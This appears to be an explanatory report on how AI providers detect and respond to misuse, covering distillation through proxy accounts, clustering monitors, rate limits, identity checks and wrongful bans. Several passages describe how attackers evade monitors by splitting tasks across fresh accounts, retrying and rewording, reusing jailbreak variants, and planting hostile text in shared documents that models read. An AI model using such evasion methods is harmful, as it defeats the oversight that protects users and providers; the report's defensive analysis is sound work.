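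Moonshot's customers did not know that its relay was sending their requests to Claude. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords while using what looked like Kimi. Another user, who Anthropic believes is likely affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. In Anthropic's log, both users' requests came from fraudulent accounts in a proxy network that served Moonshot. Linking those accounts exposes the relay but does not show which of its users did something harmful.

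Proxy services often use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a graph may also connect a real business to thousands of fraudulent accounts through shared servers and templates. To avoid blaming the company, the provider should attach these links to the key and record when each one began. If a company has two years of ordinary use and three weeks of links to a proxy network, its key was probably stolen.

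Sometimes many people share one account instead. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that the companies they accuse bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Each account would then mix several people's habits and working hours, which could make it look like a stolen account or a reseller's.

### Campaigns that use several providers

Even a perfect graph of one provider's accounts can leave out much of an operation, because OpenAI has found that actors use different models for different parts of their work. In the dating-app network, for example, Claude wrote the invented people's messages, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model produced profile pictures.

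According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of another US company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers. Many legitimate developers also use one model to grade another, and most of the evidence that would distinguish Zhipu's requests from theirs was in the other company's log.

NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their campaigns over several providers and platforms so that no single one detects them. Some of the traffic passes through gateways the agencies call aggregators, which automatically obscure user details. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators share more intelligence, as MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports.

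Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation that breaks their terms, according to a Bloomberg report that Music Business Worldwide cites. Anthropic argues that US competition law makes it harder for the companies to share this information.

Sharing details between providers also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly connects a small firm's server to a campaign and passes on the address, the firm could lose access to several services at once, and later providers might take one another's bans as confirmation. A provider can limit this by sending the reason and an expiry date with each detail. The recipient should treat the detail as one signal and look for evidence in its own log.

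Some copying involves no group of accounts that a provider could link. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them through apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges. Those users were writing to Claude for their own reasons, so their requests would not have shown that someone would later sell the answers.

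### Grouping requests by their content

A provider can also look for related requests without first working out which accounts belong together. Earlier monitors mostly relied on knowing which user sent each request. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues tested one that kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and had a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the monitor's ranking accuracy from 0.71 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But an attacker who changes accounts starts again with an empty history. The researchers note that changing accounts takes money and effort, and may create new anomalies that a provider can detect.

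A later paper with the same lead author, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for a known user by comparing each new request with earlier ones from all accounts.

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The system turns the meaning of the request and its context into numbers, as Clio does. It adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier ones, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
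3. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The system adds up the highest scores and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold and whether enough of the requests are suspicious individually.
4. If the cluster meets both conditions, or if the new request has a high score of its own, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

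Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. Because few requests reach the fourth step, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the system on simulated attacks that split hard cybersecurity exercises among agents on separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. The clustering monitor caught them after 30% fewer attacker steps. During two months of attempts to defeat it, the system also caught standard jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts.

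These results come from traffic with a much higher proportion of attacks than a real service would have. The researchers mixed in 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, while the invented service with a million users has about 4,000 ordinary requests for each hostile one. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. One likely reason is that a cluster with more benign requests contains more that happen to score highly, so the threshold has to rise.

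Clusters also join people who merely share an interest. For example, administrators asking about a newly announced flaw could fill a cluster with moderately suspicious requests. The system then sends the next administrator's question to the language model together with text from strangers. Refusing individual requests rather than banning accounts limits the harm, but an innocent user may find it hard to challenge a refusal that depends partly on what other people wrote.

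### When accounts share nothing

An attacker might leave no detail that connects the accounts. Sun and colleagues studied this case in August 2026, assuming that the service can link some identities but that attackers can obtain others it cannot link. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a program. They might all belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three programmers who have never met. If the log is the same in both cases, any rule based only on the log must treat them the same way. Adding a summary or another classifier score does not help, because the service calculates it from the same requests.

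To measure the consequences, the researchers used their 91 harmful programming tasks, the 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces, and unrelated requests from public collections. A defence counted as usable only if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of the matching benign requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

None of the ten policies the researchers tested stopped the attacks within those limits. One policy was a baseline that blocked nothing, eight were practical defences, and one had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it information on exactly which piece each request would provide. The table shows the results for five of the policies when the attacker tried each piece once.

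| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matching benign requests blocked | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Judging a running summary with the new request | 97.6% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Matching requests to known pieces and keeping count | 93.9% | 1.4% | No |
| Keeping count across all users with exact knowledge of each piece | 0% | 22.3% | No |

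The clustering monitor did poorly here partly because Sun and colleagues included innocent people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Brown and colleagues had mixed their attacks with ordinary coding and web conversations, most of which presumably had little in common with the attacks. Sun and colleagues' version of the monitor separated requests for the listed pieces from unrelated traffic with a ranking accuracy of 0.97. Its accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it had to tell an attacker's request from an innocent one for the same piece.

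The last policy shows why better understanding of the requests isn't enough. It had accurate information about what every answer could contribute, and it stopped every attack. But it also blocked more than a fifth of the matching benign requests, because it combined the activity of unrelated people. When the researchers made it count separately for each group of linked requests, it blocked no benign requests, but every attack that used fresh identities succeeded.

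### Why innocent users' accounts decide the outcome

Sun and colleagues also calculated what an ideal defence could achieve, and found that it depends on how innocent users' requests are spread over accounts. In the worst case, every innocent user who wants one of the pieces arrives through a new account, just as the attacker does. To be sure of stopping a task, the service must then block every request for at least one of its pieces. Even if it always chooses the piece that the fewest innocent users want, stopping all 91 tasks means blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 benign requests, or 17.54%. Stopping only the quarter of the tasks that require blocking the fewest benign requests would still block 2.23% of all benign requests, more than twice the limit.

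In the best case, all the benign requests for a piece come from one stable, recognisable group, such as a development team that has used the same account for years. The service can choose one piece per task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar group. This stops an attacker who uses a fresh account and tries only once. It also wrongly blocks each stable group once, which comes to 91 requests, or 0.80%. Only the accounts behind the benign requests differ from the worst case.

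Real services fall in between. When the researchers assigned benign requests to groups at random and allowed 1% of those requests to be blocked, a rule that blocked unfamiliar groups still let about 80% of attacks succeed in the median case. Such a rule is also hardest on newcomers, such as a student whose new account has no history to distinguish it from an attacker's.

The best case also depends on the attacker giving up after one attempt. With the same 1% limit, 37% of attacks succeed if the attacker can try each piece twice, and 92% succeed with sixteen attempts. After each refusal, the attacker knows to try something else, while the service still can't tell whether it has stopped an attacker or an ordinary programmer.

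Wrongful blocks, like false flags, would fall heavily on legitimate users who need the listed pieces. Suppose 2% of the 20 million ordinary requests in the invented service ask for one of those pieces. If the service blocks 17.54% of them, it makes about 70,000 wrongful blocks a day. That is only 0.35% of all ordinary requests, but more than one in six of the ordinary requests for those pieces.

These results apply only when the service has no independent evidence about who receives the answers. The tasks and benign requests are artificial, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that real users' accounts are grouped in the ways they tested. The operations that Anthropic uncovered left links between their accounts, since it is difficult to run thousands of accounts without reusing a card, server or template. But published cases can include only operations whose accounts someone managed to link,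 so we can't tell from them how many other operations left no links.

In the same benchmark, a monitor given the identity of each answer's recipient stopped every attack with no wrongful blocks. No real service has that information, but reliable payment records, an established reputation or identity checks can provide part of it. A service can also limit retries, make new identities harder to obtain, or restrict what a user can do with an answer, for example by letting code run only in an isolated environment.

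Making new identities expensive works much better against large campaigns than small ones. If each identity cost an attacker $20, replacing Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would cost about $108,000, but using a new identity for each of the about four pieces of a benchmark task would cost only about $80. The $20 might keep out some of the students whose new accounts the service could not tell from the attacker's.

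## Choosing a response that fits the evidence

A provider that can't tell a student's new account from an attacker's still has to decide how to respond when one triggers an alert. The table lists several options short of closing the account, roughly from mildest to harshest. The order depends on the user. Many people, for example, would rather have one request refused than send a company their passport.

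| Response | Effect on an attacker | Effect on an innocent user | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | The attack continues but leaves more evidence | Nothing visible, though staff may read the user's text | Anthropic, while tracing fake accounts to one organisation |
| Warn | Learns that the provider has noticed | Worry, and a chance to explain | OpenAI, by email |
| Slow down | Fewer attempts per hour | Waiting | OpenAI, by holding back text for extra checks |
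| Ask for verification | Needs an identity for each account | Gives up personal data or loses access | Anthropic, on signs of resale |
| Route to a less capable model | Gets weaker help | Gets weaker help | OpenAI, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 |
| Refuse | Has to try again | Loses one answer | Anthropic, for ransomware development, according to Guru and colleagues |
| Hold the organisation | Loses the use of its keys | Colleagues and customers lose access too | Anthropic, after unusual activity |
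| Ban | Needs a new account | Loses the service and perhaps a business | Anthropic, for illicit distillation |

### What the milder responses do

Watching barely affects an innocent user, but it can let an attacker do a lot of harm. Anthropic tries to attribute a network of proxy accounts to one organisation before it acts, so that it can shut down the whole operation instead of one account at a time. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, though, each extra day of watching would have given the copiers nearly three million more exchanges.

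A warning may stop someone who is careless or curious. But a determined attacker learns from it that recent requests attracted attention, and an innocent user may not know what to change. In a forum post, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, an OpenAI customer claims to have received one after ordinary work on web pages. The only unusual project the customer could think of was an HTML editor. Outsiders can't check the claim, but anyone who received such a warning by mistake would have to guess at the cause.

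OpenAI also delays some biology and cybersecurity requests while it runs further checks. The user doesn't need to do anything, and the delay doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. If the answer fails the check, OpenAI suggests asking for something narrower, with a defensive purpose and no unnecessary detail. This is sensible advice for an administrator, but an attacker would reword the request in much the same way, so a provider that gives this advice shouldn't treat a single rewording as a sign of malicious intent.

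### Rerouting, refusing and cutting off access

Rerouting lets a suspected attacker keep working, but with a model that is less able to do harm. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, after repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's GPT-5.3-Codex requests until the user joined its trusted-access programme or the measure expired. Vaughan also found dozens of reports of false positives from developers.

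When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so that they can edit the message. Attackers can learn from the notice that a classifier flagged their request, but without it, a developer might unknowingly rely on a weaker model's code review.

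Anthropic refuses attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning rather than passing them to an older model, presumably because that model's reasoning would be worth copying too.

Refusals can also cost users money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything. It does this only for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. A penetration tester whose request triggers the cybersecurity classifier before Claude has written anything is not charged.

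Pausing an organisation also affects members who aren't suspected of anything. If a member's own account is in good standing but Anthropic has paused their organisation, it tells them so and gives them a button to request a review. A ban is usually the hardest response to undo, but a provider can reduce the damage by letting banned users export their data or delete their account. Banned Claude users can log in to do both, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

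OpenAI's response depends on the subject. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may revoke access for seven days, and users who think this is a mistake can ask OpenAI to restore it sooner. For a high-confidence biology or chemistry violation, it blocks the end user's safety identifier. OpenAI says it currently cannot undo such a block, so the provider needs much stronger evidence before imposing one.

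### How a rate limit works

A rate limit slows down everyone, including users who have triggered no alert. Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, in which each token is a permit to send one request rather than a piece of text. The bucket fills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request uses one token, and a request sent when the bucket is empty returns an error.

Suppose the bucket holds ten permits and gains one per second. A developer whose program sends 30 requests at once after a quiet spell will have ten accepted and 20 rejected. If the program retries as permits arrive, the last request gets through 20 seconds later. Over any period of *t* seconds, the most a user can send is

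requests = bucket size + refill rate × *t*.

A full bucket of ten permits that refills at 60 permits a minute allows 10 + 60 = 70 requests in a minute. A bucket of 60 with the same refill rate would allow 120. A larger bucket blocks fewer requests from people who work in bursts, but it lets an attacker try more wordings before the limit takes effect.

A rate limit of 60 requests per minute might be enforced as one per second, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, so a short burst can fail even if the user sends very little for the rest of the minute. Anthropic also limits sharp increases in use. This would slow down a thief who has just stolen the key of a company that normally sends few requests, but also a small business whose use jumps after a newspaper writes about it.

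### Whom a rate limit hurts

How a limit affects innocent users depends on what the provider counts. The following examples use a limit of 60 requests per minute.

If the limit applies to each network address, it mostly hurts people who share one. A university with 5,000 students behind a single address, each sending 20 requests over an eight-hour day, averages 208 requests per minute, and the service would reject about 70% of them. An office of 500 people sending requests at the same rate would average only 21 per minute and might exceed the limit only at busy times, such as just after lunch. An attacker with residential proxies has a separate address for each account and would be unaffected.

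If the limit applies to each key, it hurts businesses with many end users. The writing app in the earlier example has 20,000 users who send 200,000 requests a day through one key, but a limit of 60 per minute allows at most 86,400 a day. One heavy user can also use up the shared allowance, unless the app limits each user.

A limit on each account hurts developers who use the service heavily. Someone running ten coding agents, each calling the model every five seconds, needs 120 requests per minute but would get only 60. Anthropic sets limits for each organisation, so colleagues share an allowance, but the organisation can divide it among workspaces.

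Providers avoid much of this harm by setting high limits. An organisation on Anthropic's Start tier can send between 1,000 and 4,000 requests per minute, depending on the model. New organisations may start with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and Anthropic raises them automatically as the organisations build a history. These lower limits restrict new fake accounts, but also honest newcomers.

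Rate limits do little against an operation with thousands of accounts. A limit of 1,000 requests per minute would allow each account 1.44 million a day, about 1,700 times the average per account on the Alibaba campaign's busiest day. Even a limit of 20 requests a day, the average for an ordinary user in the invented service, would have let Moonshot's 5,380 accounts send 107,600 a day, far more than the roughly 30,000 they needed.

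Rate limits are more useful against one stolen key or a runaway program. A provider can also limit flagged requests instead of all requests. Pausing an account for the rest of the day after six flags would interrupt very few specialists and barely affect a university full of students with ordinary questions, but it would also miss most of the careful attackers in the earlier example.

### Weighing harm prevented against harm done

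To choose between responses, a provider can estimate how much harm each would prevent and subtract the harm it would do to innocent users. If *p* is the chance that the suspect is an attacker, *s* the share of the harm that the response stops, *H* the harm of an attack that nobody stops and *C* the harm of the response to an innocent user, then

net benefit = *psH* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose a suspect has a 12% chance of being an attacker, which was the precision of the three-flag rule once the example included specialists. In invented units of harm, a missed attack counts as 500, a wrongful ban as 50 and a wrongful identity check as 5. If a ban stops the attack completely, its net benefit is 0.12 × 500 − 0.88 × 50 = 16. If an identity check stops 80% of the harm, its net benefit is 0.12 × 0.8 × 500 − 0.88 × 5, or about 44. Both responses are better than doing nothing, which has a net benefit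 of zero, but the check is much better than the ban.

Different assumptions can reverse the order.

| Assumption changed | Net benefit of a ban | Net benefit of an identity check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 44 |
| A missed attack costs 2,000 | 196 | 188 |
| A missed attack costs 100 | −32 | 5 |
| A wrongful ban costs 10 | 51 | 44 |
| A wrongful identity check costs 40 | 16 | 13 |
| Banned attackers return, so a ban stops only 60% | −8 | 44 |

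The last row is probably the most realistic for attackers who have spare accounts. In that case, a ban does more harm than good at 12%, because the innocent suspects stay banned and many of the attackers come back.

Better evidence can also change which response is best. With the original costs, an identity check is worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above about 1%, and a ban becomes the better choice above 31%. If a reviewer finds an independent signal that is ten times as common among attackers as among innocent users, the chance of guilt rises from 12% to about 58%, which would justify a ban. Watching for another day may therefore be worth the risk if it is likely to produce such a signal.

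The same evidence can justify different responses for different accounts. Banning an innocent hobbyist's day-old account might do 50 units of harm, while wrongly suspending a clinic whose software depends on the model might do 5,000. If there is a 12% chance that the clinic's account is being used for an attack, suspending it does an expected 4,400 units of harm and prevents only 60.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model at the time, with almost all biology questions rerouted to the less capable Opus 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. If one biology question in 100,000 is hostile and rerouting stops it completely, rerouting every question is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least about 100,000 times as bad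 as rerouting a legitimate question. A missed attack could plausibly be that much worse if it involved a biological weapon, but not if it involved spam.

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier by rewriting the rules it learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retraining it. This reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the new version still catches every hostile question, a missed attack would have to be only about 15,000 times as bad as a needless fallback for the classifier to be worthwhile. Patients asking about lab results benefited most. Toxicologists and virologists still got the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

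Adding up harms in this way hides who suffers them. Nearly all the innocent suspects in the example are specialists, and most specialists would face at least one identity check in a month. The provider can reduce this burden by recording who has passed, so that a toxicologist has to prove her identity only once, rather than after every busy day.

### When someone provokes a block on purpose

Some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock the owner out. Automatically responding to flags creates a similar risk if an attacker can get someone else's account flagged.

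One way to do this is to plant text that the victim's model will read. Anthropic's classifiers check the user's message, files, web search results and material from connected services, and the company warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. A hostile passage in a shared document could therefore switch every user whose model reads it to a weaker model. If the provider also counted these flags toward an alert, innocent users could come under suspicion. The provider can guard against this by giving little weight to flags on text the user didn't write.

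If a company sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over one user's abuse, so a competitor or an angry customer could get the company cut off with just an account on its product. If the company does send identifiers, OpenAI may revoke only that user's access, after human review and warnings.

Identifiers don't remove the risk completely. OpenAI expects its customers to prevent blocked people from signing up again, and a customer can still lose its access after repeated violations. The customer also has to attach the identifier on its own server. If the user's browser supplied it, a malicious user could send another person's identifier and get that person blocked, and there is currently no way to reverse the block.

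An attacker can also take a business offline by exhausting its spending limit. An organisation on Anthropic's Start tier can spend at most $500 a month on the API, after which Anthropic pauses its access until the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. A hostile user who ran up $500 on the third of the month could leave a small app without a model for nearly four weeks, even if no filter had flagged any requests. The app's owner can prevent this by giving each user a daily allowance.

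Providers can make these attacks less effective by warning a business before they suspend it. OpenAI usually allows seven days after a warning, which gives the business time to find the person responsible but also gives a real attacker an extra week.

### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme lets specialists show that their work is legitimate before it triggers an alert. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has Blue and Red tiers, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers.

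| Tier | Who can apply | Work that meets fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Checking reported weaknesses, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Authorised attacks on one's own or a consenting owner's systems, research into new weaknesses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
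| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Penetration tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who applies to OpenAI needs a paid plan, a successful identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves who is logging in. A key stored on a phone does not count. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Such security rules are useful because a thief gains more from a verified account than from an ordinary one. Anthropic also requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would soon stop working.

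A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. These rules would exclude a skilled tester who started a company six months ago and has neither accreditation nor public credit. For Specialized Access, Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant.

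Approval loosens the safeguards without removing them. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI says that Daybreak's looser safeguards apply only after the user or administrator turns them on, and that Blue members still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies may still refuse approved users' requests by mistake.

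Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked its writer's work one morning and Anthropic approved his or her application about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a specific organisation. That would favour well-known researchers over those whose employers keep their findings secret. Anthropic now aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though it says high demand is delaying the latter.

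Both programmes exclude people on free plans and individuals who want the tiers for offensive testing, though OpenAI makes a few exceptions. OpenAI also excludes minors and people in some regions. Companies that sell security products face further restrictions. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and directs these companies to a separate partner programme. Anthropic reviews each service or product separately and does not yet accept any that let customers prompt the model directly.

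Biologists have separate programmes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations doing legitimate research, and OpenAI has a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences. None of these programmes would help the novelist writing the poisoning scene, because she has no accreditation and no laboratory to vouch for her.

### The argument over identity checks

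Providers argue that checking users lets them allow specialists to do more. In arguing for trusted access, OpenAI says that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction for good-faith work". Evidence about the person can help when the request alone reveals too little. Anthropic similarly argues that powerful biology tools require information about users' accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse. It also requires identity checks for ordinary accounts that show signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries, and bans those that fail.

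Identity checks require people to trust an AI company with their documents. A chat history may contain questions about an illness, a divorce or a crime. Once the provider has a passport on file, a data breach or a court order could connect those questions to a legal name. A pseudonymous account offers some protection against that link, which matters most to people such as dissidents and whistleblowers. A provider can reduce the risk by having a separate company check the document and return only a yes or no, but that company then has the passport.

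Trusted access often also requires users to give up the privacy of their requests. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations have an exemption for internal use. A security firm that has promised its clients that nobody else will store their data may have to choose between keeping that promise and using the better model.

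Some honest people can't pass verification, for example because they have no current ID, live in an excluded region or own the wrong kind of security key. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A fault in OpenAI's own process also caused it to remove Blue access from some individuals. The company apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

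The decision rule should account for these failures. If a quarter of innocent suspects can't or won't complete the check and lose their accounts, the average harm from a wrongful check rises from 5 to 17.5, and the check's net benefit falls from 44 to about 33. That is still twice the net benefit of a ban, but 22 of every 100 suspects would be innocent people who lose access. A provider could avoid much of this harm by offering them the less capable model instead of banning them.

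Passing a verification check also doesn't prove that a customer's requests are legitimate, because a verified company can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen key. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quoted one analyst who compared OpenAI's verification of API customers to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering. Another pointed out that it verified organisations and not their individual users.

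Identity checks, like other measures that make new identities harder to obtain, do little to stop a single attacker who has a genuine passport and no record of misuse, so the provider still has to monitor verified users.

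## Finding and correcting wrongful blocks

A provider that monitors verified users will sometimes mistakenly ban one of them, as well as people who never had a way to verify. It usually learns of the mistake only if the user appeals. For each half-year, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and appeals it granted. Figures are available for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

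| Period | Bans | Appeals | Appeals granted | Overturn rate | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that the provider grants. It roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, while bans rose about eightfold. At the previous rate, the provider would have granted about 13,000 of the 398,000 appeals instead of 42,000.

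The counts alone don't explain the jump. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting them. The mix of bans may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic said it banned accounts for violating its Usage Policy. In January 2026, when it reported the 1.45 million bans of the previous half-year, it also cited violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). More region bans could raise the overturn rate, because a user wrongly placed in an unsupported country can prove where they live more easily than a penetration tester can prove good intentions.

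### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Very different numbers of wrongful bans can produce the same published figures. Suppose 22,000 (2%) of the 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 were wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly banned users appealed and two-thirds of their appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have granted about 1,500 appeals. It would also have granted 1,500 if only 2,000 bans (about 0.2%) were wrong and three-quarters of those users appealed and won.

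Many wrongly banned users probably never appeal, since opening an account with a competitor takes a few minutes. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has even less reason to appeal, because replacing an account is easier than defending it. These accounts add many bans but few appeals, so the share of bans overturned can look low even if many legitimate users are banned. Some guilty users appeal, and a few may win with a convincing story, so a granted appeal doesn't prove that the ban was wrong.

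Appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans even as the number of bans rose greatly in 2026. That share should have fallen sharply if nearly all the extra bans had hit fake accounts whose operators never appeal. Either the extra bans hit many people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of fake accounts started appealing too.

Neither ratio is a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of legitimate users, and the table contains only bans and appeals. The bans also include people who broke a rule without attacking anything, such as a student in an unsupported country who wanted help with homework. Anthropic can correctly ban that student under its rules, but the ban doesn't measure how well its classifiers recognise attackers.

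OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, and links to separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services moderate content. Those reports cover only EU users. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they count each action separately when one piece of content leads to several, and they count warnings as suspensions, so their suspension totals include people who never lost access.

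Online platforms in general reverse their decisions much more often than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. Many of those decisions removed a single post, though, which is easier for a reviewer to judge than months of conversations with a model.

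### Reviewing a random sample of bans

A provider can estimate its errors directly by reviewing a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers examine 400 bans and judge eight of them wrong. That is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%. (A range calculated this way contains the true share in at least 95 out of 100 samples.)

If a review of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans gave this invented result, the best estimate would be 228,000 wrongful bans, with an interval of about 100,000 to 445,000. Even the low end is more than twice the number of appeals Anthropic granted. In a service with 50 million legitimate users, 228,000 wrongful bans would be a false-positive rate of about 0.46%.

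A larger sample of 1,600 bans with 32 errors gives the same 2% estimate but narrows the interval to between 1.4% and 2.8%. At half an hour per ban, reviewing this sample takes 800 hours, or 20 weeks of one person's work. Even if the smaller sample contained no errors, the true share could still be 0.75%, which is about 85,000 people out of 11.4 million.

When reviewers check a sample of bans, their judgement matters as much as the size of the sample. Reviewers who know that every account they see was banned may look for reasons to agree with the decision. To reduce this bias, the provider can hide the original decision and mix in accounts that it investigated but did not ban. It should also draw the sample soon after the bans, before it deletes the text that reviewers need.

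Some cases, such as the possible contractor on account A-4417, will remain unclear even with the full text. Reviewers need to be able to mark these as undecided, because forcing a verdict would hide the uncertainty. If they judge eight of 400 bans wrong and can't decide on another 40, between 2% and 12% of the bans in the sample were wrong. The provider can narrow that range by asking the 40 users what they were doing, which would give the possible contractor a chance to send a work order.

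OpenAI says in its DSA report for 2024 that people review most of the individual violations that can lead to the closure of an account, and that experts regularly review those people's work. Human raters also check samples of the automated systems' output. But the report's section "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" gives no estimate of how many closures were wrong. It reports a 42% improvement in one of OpenAI's moderation models, from which a banned user can infer little about the chance of a mistake.

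### Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

Because false flags cluster on specialists, the average error rate over all bans can hide a much higher rate among them. Suppose a provider bans a million accounts, 20,000 of them for cybersecurity or biology, and 30% of those 20,000 are banned wrongly. A random sample of 400 bans would include about eight from this group, of which two or three would be errors. That is far too few to show that 30% of the group is innocent.

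The provider can instead sample each group separately, as in this invented review.

| Reason for the ban | All bans | Bans reviewed | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity or biology | 20,000 | 200 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Anything else | 980,000 | 200 | 1 | 4,900 |

The estimates add up to 10,900 wrongful bans, or about 1.1% of all bans. Dividing the 61 errors by the 400 reviewed bans would give 15%, which is too high because specialists make up a far larger share of the sample than of the full list of bans. The provider has to calculate the error rate for each group and then weight it by the group's size.

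This sample gives a useful estimate of the error rate for the specialists, with an interval of about 24% to 37%, but it is much less informative about everyone else. One error in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, or 27,000 people. A provider that also wants an accurate total should review more bans from the large group.

The provider often won't know a user's profession, so it has to group bans by what it does know, such as the stated reason, the rule that raised the alert or the language of the requests. Bans based on links between accounts should have their own group, since one wrong link can implicate many customers.

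### A security researcher's closed account

In one contested ban, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j, who was investigating the advertising on a 2025 Samsung television. The account was closed on 23 October 2026, about two days after the researcher published claims that the television collected audio and screenshots. OpenAI gave the reason as "Cyber Abuse" in an email that included an appeal button, according to the Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026).

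The researcher denies using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit weaknesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*. The researcher says the work was only local reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to learn how it operates, and blames a primitive classifier for the ban. The researcher estimates that the ban also cost about $500.

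Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X that people should not lose their accounts simply for reverse engineering a device. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he said the blocks were largely accidental and resulted from difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem.

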